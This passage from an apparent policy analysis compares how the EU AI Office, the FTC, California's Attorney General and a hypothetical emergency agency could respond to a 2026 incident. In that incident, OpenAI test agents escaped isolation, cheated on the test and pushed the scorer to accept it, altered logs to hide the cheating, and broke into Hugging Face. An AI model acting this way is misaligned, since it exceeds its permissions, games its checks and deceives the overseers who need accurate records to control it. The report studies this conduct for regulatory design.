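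News sites soon reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) did so on 17 October, citing Euronews. Nearly seven weeks later, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". A request is legally very different from a formal investigation, but a customer reading the headlines would not have noticed the difference.

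A company can suffer lasting damage from an accusation that does not hold up. In March 2002 the US Justice Department charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and a jury convicted it in June. Clients left, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, gave up auditing public companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. The Enron scandal might have ruined Andersen anyway. Still, having a court separate from the prosecutors decide the case did not protect the firm, because most of the damage happened before the court had finished.

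Britain's FCA tried to name companies under investigation earlier but had to drop the plan. It normally announces an investigation into a firm it regulates only in "exceptional circumstances". In February 2024 it proposed to do so whenever it thought this was in the public interest, and to give the firm one business day's notice. Clifford Chance's *FCA drops name and shame proposals for regulated firms* (2025) explains that the FCA wanted to be more transparent and to educate and deter other firms sooner.

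The financial industry objected almost unanimously to the FCA's plan to name more firms under investigation. According to Accountancy Age's *FCA abandons plan to ‘name and shame’ more firms under investigation* (2025), critics said early disclosure could unfairly tarnish a firm, and many investigations end without any penalty. The FCA then offered ten days' notice and agreed to consider the effect on the firm (CMS, *Regulator retreat*). This did not satisfy the industry, and the FCA dropped the plan on 12 March 2025.

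The FCA kept some parts of its proposals. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA drops name and shame and DI proposals* (2025) reports that the FCA will still confirm an investigation that the firm or another regulator has already announced, and will warn the public about unauthorised businesses. The FCA also decided to publish more about what it is investigating without naming the firms.

Withholding the company's name would not work for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that anyone could guess which one the regulator meant. The rule about confirming what is already public would be more useful. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself, so a regulator that confirmed it was investigating would have done little extra harm. If a regulator suspects a problem that is not public, it could stay silent until the formal accusation, unless users need a warning to protect themselves. If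 it clears a company, it should announce that as prominently as it announced the investigation.

### The AI Office's first months

Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, several experts argued that the AI Office had little time to establish its reputation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". SaferAI was one of the organisations behind an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

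Suppose a developer with annual sales of €20 billion is deciding whether to spend €50 million on better safeguards. The maximum fine is €600 million. If it cares only about money and ignores any damage to its reputation, it will pay for the safeguards only if it thinks the chance of that fine without them is above one in 12. It could raise its estimate of that chance if the agency fines a rival early, or lower it to almost zero if the agency only sends polite letters for a year.

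Christoph made a similar argument in May. The Commission had opened proceedings against X about four months after the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms, and he believes other platforms took the law more seriously as a result. He does not document that change. He also named three early choices by which to judge the AI Office.

He first asked whether the Commission would send requests for information by early August or soon after, ideally to every company that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. It sent requests within three weeks, but left out some developers of the most advanced models. He also wanted it to scrutinise non-signatories more closely. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, since it has named so few recipients, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed. Finally, he hoped it would turn its dialogues with developers into binding commitments.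 By early December it had not announced any.

The Commission's statements were bolder than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for AI providers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. Its next known step against the companies was to send OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, according to ECO. Developers may stop believing the Commission's threats if only more questions follow.

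Some members of the European Parliament already had doubts about what the Office knew. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. This was a little unfair to the Office, which could not yet compel anyone to give it information. But when audiences expect an agency to understand the technology, they lose some respect for it if it learns of an incident only when the public does.

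The Commission's caution may still be sensible. If it opens formal proceedings in December or January, as Bloomberg's sources expect, it will have moved about as fast as it did against X, and within Touzet's six months. Its legal position is also uncertain. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the AI Act to a model during testing, but that the Act would apply if the model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers believe the Act covers only models already on the market. If the Commission based its first fine on the official's reading and a court rejected that reading, the Office would become known for losing in court.

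A charge of failing to report the incidents would avoid that question, but Virkkunen has said both companies reported them. The Commission could instead examine how each company assessed the risks of models it already sells in the EU. That case would attract less attention than one about escaped agents, but it would be easier to defend in court.

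## One incident under each structure

The Hugging Face attack took place in July 2026, a few weeks before the European Commission gained the power to fine AI developers, so the Commission could not respond with its full powers. But OpenAI has published enough about the attack to work out what each enforcement structure could have done.

### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. The company intended the AI agents to work in isolation, but they went online to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research prototype that the company never intended to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

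- 26 May: Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and sees an agent using an improvised message board.
- 27 June: A security alert leads on-call staff to the cyber test. They advise that it can continue.
- 5 July: After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut the service down. Cyber tests resume on 7 July.
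- 8 July: Agents get back online.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible.
- 20 July: OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain them.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its role publicly.
- 23–25 July: OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with the prototype's model family, then stops all training and use of the prototype.

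OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company also delayed other large training runs, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs the company missed or failed to act on.

Outsiders have checked part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system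 accept it.

### What the authorities did

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who complained of learning about the attack from a company blog, also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Benifei's complaint and the officials' statement could both be true if the Commission did not pass on what it knew to Parliament.

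The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, and it then sent requests for information. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings.

In the United States, the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents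 and safeguards, and some marketing materials. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before.

To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Hugging Face attack alone looks like weak evidence of such injury, because the victim was a company and its customers' models and data were apparently not harmed.

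The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is also asking whether the companies misled customers about safety, which might be easier to prove.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of either kind. It can impose or negotiate restrictions and seek fines if the company later violates them. President Trump has resisted new AI rules, citing the power of law enforcement bodies to "rein things in". He can dismiss the FTC's commissioners, so the outcome may depend partly on him. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted on 1 October that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

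California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation in September, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after its disclosure. California made a formal accusation before the Commission did, even though the Commission can decide its case without a court.

### The same attack under three designs

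Suppose the same events happened in July 2027, with the EU's powers in force and the other laws unchanged. The first two designs are the AI Act and a lawsuit by California's Attorney General. The third is a hypothetical agency that can immediately stop a model, including one in internal use. The agency's order lapses after 72 hours unless the agency asks a court to extend it, as in ARI's blueprint. A court sets any fine.

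| Question | EU integrated agency | Attorney general and court | Emergency agency and prompt court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A developer's report, a tip or the Commission's own questions | A complaint, a tip or press reports | A developer's report or the agency's own monitoring |
| Does the law reach an unreleased model under test? | *Inference:* possibly, but the Act's research exemption makes this doubtful | *Inference:* probably, under general laws on unfair practices and nuisance | Yes, by assumption |
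| How do officials secure evidence? | Written demands and access to the model | Subpoenas, then discovery and sworn testimony | An immediate order to preserve records, by assumption |
| When could the first binding order to stop come? | *Inference:* within weeks, if there is evidence of a breach | *Inference:* within days of a request to a judge | The day officials learn of the danger |
| Who tests the technical account? | The AI Office and outside experts, then the EU courts if the developer appeals | Each side's experts, before a judge | Agency staff, then a judge who can appoint a neutral expert |
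| What is the largest final sanction? | A fine of 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model | An injunction, repayment of unlawful gains and $2,500 per violation | A fine within limits the legislature sets, and a lasting court order |

If officials had learned of the attack when OpenAI did, no order under any of these designs would have prevented it. The break-in ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its agents until 20 July. Even an agency that issued an order the next day would have stopped the model only two days before OpenAI reported shutting down the whole model family.

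### Whether the law reaches the test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached the internet, but this seems weak. The Act describes real-world testing as something a company sets up to gather data, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline. The Commission would have a better case about GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market. These are inferences, since no court has interpreted the exemption.

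Timing is another obstacle to a fine over the attack itself. The AI Act's duties already applied in July 2026, but its provision on fines did not. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and courts may treat a large regulatory fine as criminal. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission can fine it only for conduct from 2 August onwards, such as a failure to correct its risk assessment. This too is an inference.

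California's older laws do not distinguish between released and unreleased models. When he served the subpoena, Bonta said that developers must not enable cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or after release, according to the California Attorney General's Office. But computer crime laws generally require that someone acted knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. It would probably be easier to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were unfairly poor than that the company committed a computer crime.

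The main federal proposals might not have given an emergency agency any power over this attack. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but the known harm fell far below its threshold, so officials would have had to show that much worse harm was imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing.

### Securing and testing the evidence

Investigators could not rely on the logs alone, because OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating. The company also had to rebuild compromised machines to make them safe, which can destroy evidence unless someone copies it first. OpenAI kept the prototype's weights in restricted storage, so an investigator with access could in principle repeat parts of the test.

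Some of the most useful analysis may be hard to obtain. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside experts to help with the investigation, including some to assist its lawyers. In an American lawsuit, OpenAI might claim that this work is confidential. Such claims can fail. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though lawyers had helped commission it.

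The METR and Redwood investigators were independent of OpenAI, but the company set the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, which matter most in deciding whether managers were careless. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving and wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and training data.

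A commenter on the report's LessWrong page suggested access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. The Board cannot fine airlines, and the law bars its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI equivalent could work alongside any of the three designs. Engineers might speak more openly to it, but the enforcer would have to gather its own evidence.

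### Problems that a different structure would not solve

OpenAI had at least three chances to alert a regulator before the attack began on 11 July. If the law had required a report within 72 hours, officials would have heard about the events of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July by 29 May, 30 June and 8 July respectively. With a 15-day deadline, only the first report would have been due before the attack.

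However, California's definition of a critical safety incident probably covers none of these events, because they caused no serious harm outside the company. A legislature that wants earlier warnings would have to require reports when a model breaks out of its test environment, even if nobody gets hurt. Officials would then need enough expertise to recognize the danger in a reported event that OpenAI's on-call staff had not considered serious enough to stop the test.

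A reporting duty also does nothing if a company does not know what its models have done. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found its three incidents only after reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Office's staff is too small to do such a search easily. The law could instead require developers to search their logs regularly and let officials check a sample.

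Victims may also have trouble making a formal complaint. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A separate channel does, but only companies that build products on the model can use it. A company attacked by an AI agent would therefore apparently have no dedicated channel unless it also built products on the model. Insiders can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, but only if they recognise that something is wrong.

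### If the danger had continued

On 29 July, six days after reporting that the whole model family had been shut down, OpenAI found another version of the prototype still running. Suppose agents had still been attacking other companies then, and OpenAI had insisted the problem was under control.

The emergency agency would then be the best of the three designs. The Commission would need evidence that OpenAI had probably broken the AI Act, not just evidence of danger. An attorney general might get a temporary order within a day, but he would have to tell the judge which systems to shut down, using information mostly from OpenAI. The emergency agency's officials would already supervise the company, so they could name the systems themselves and require proof that every copy had stopped. A judge could hear OpenAI's objections within days, while the model stayed off.

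### If the dispute had been about a safety test

Now suppose no agents had escaped, but a regulator claimed OpenAI's test environment was too weak. After the actual attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the cyber test. The company says the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls.

A hundredfold improvement may still leave a serious risk. If a model had attacked its test environment in one run out of 50, it would still do so in one out of 5,000. A company that ran 100,000 tests would expect 20 attacks, and whether that was acceptable would depend on how well the environment could withstand them.

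If OpenAI agreed to pause the test in the meantime, a ruling would not be urgent, and it would be worth waiting for a decision-maker who had not already called the environment unsafe. An expert agency could bring the case before a specialist tribunal, or before a judge who appointed a neutral expert to repeat the test. An integrated agency could also work if a separate committee decided the case and a court could fully review it. A state attorney general with few technical staff would find it harder to meet the burden of proof.

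### If the developer had lied

OpenAI itself disclosed the warnings it had missed. Suppose another developer told officials that it first noticed a problem on 19 July, although its managers had known about it since May.

The case would then depend on who knew what and when. A generalist judge can decide that by reading internal messages and hearing engineers testify under oath, without understanding much about AI. The Commission could fine the developer for misleading it, but it would be judging a lie told to its own officials, in a procedure that gives the developer no right to an oral hearing. A prosecutor and a separate court would be better for this case.

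A court can also hold individuals responsible. In 2022, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a hack. The FTC could not have convicted him itself. But a criminal trial takes years, so if someone at an AI developer concealed a model that was still dangerous, officials would first need an emergency order to stop it.
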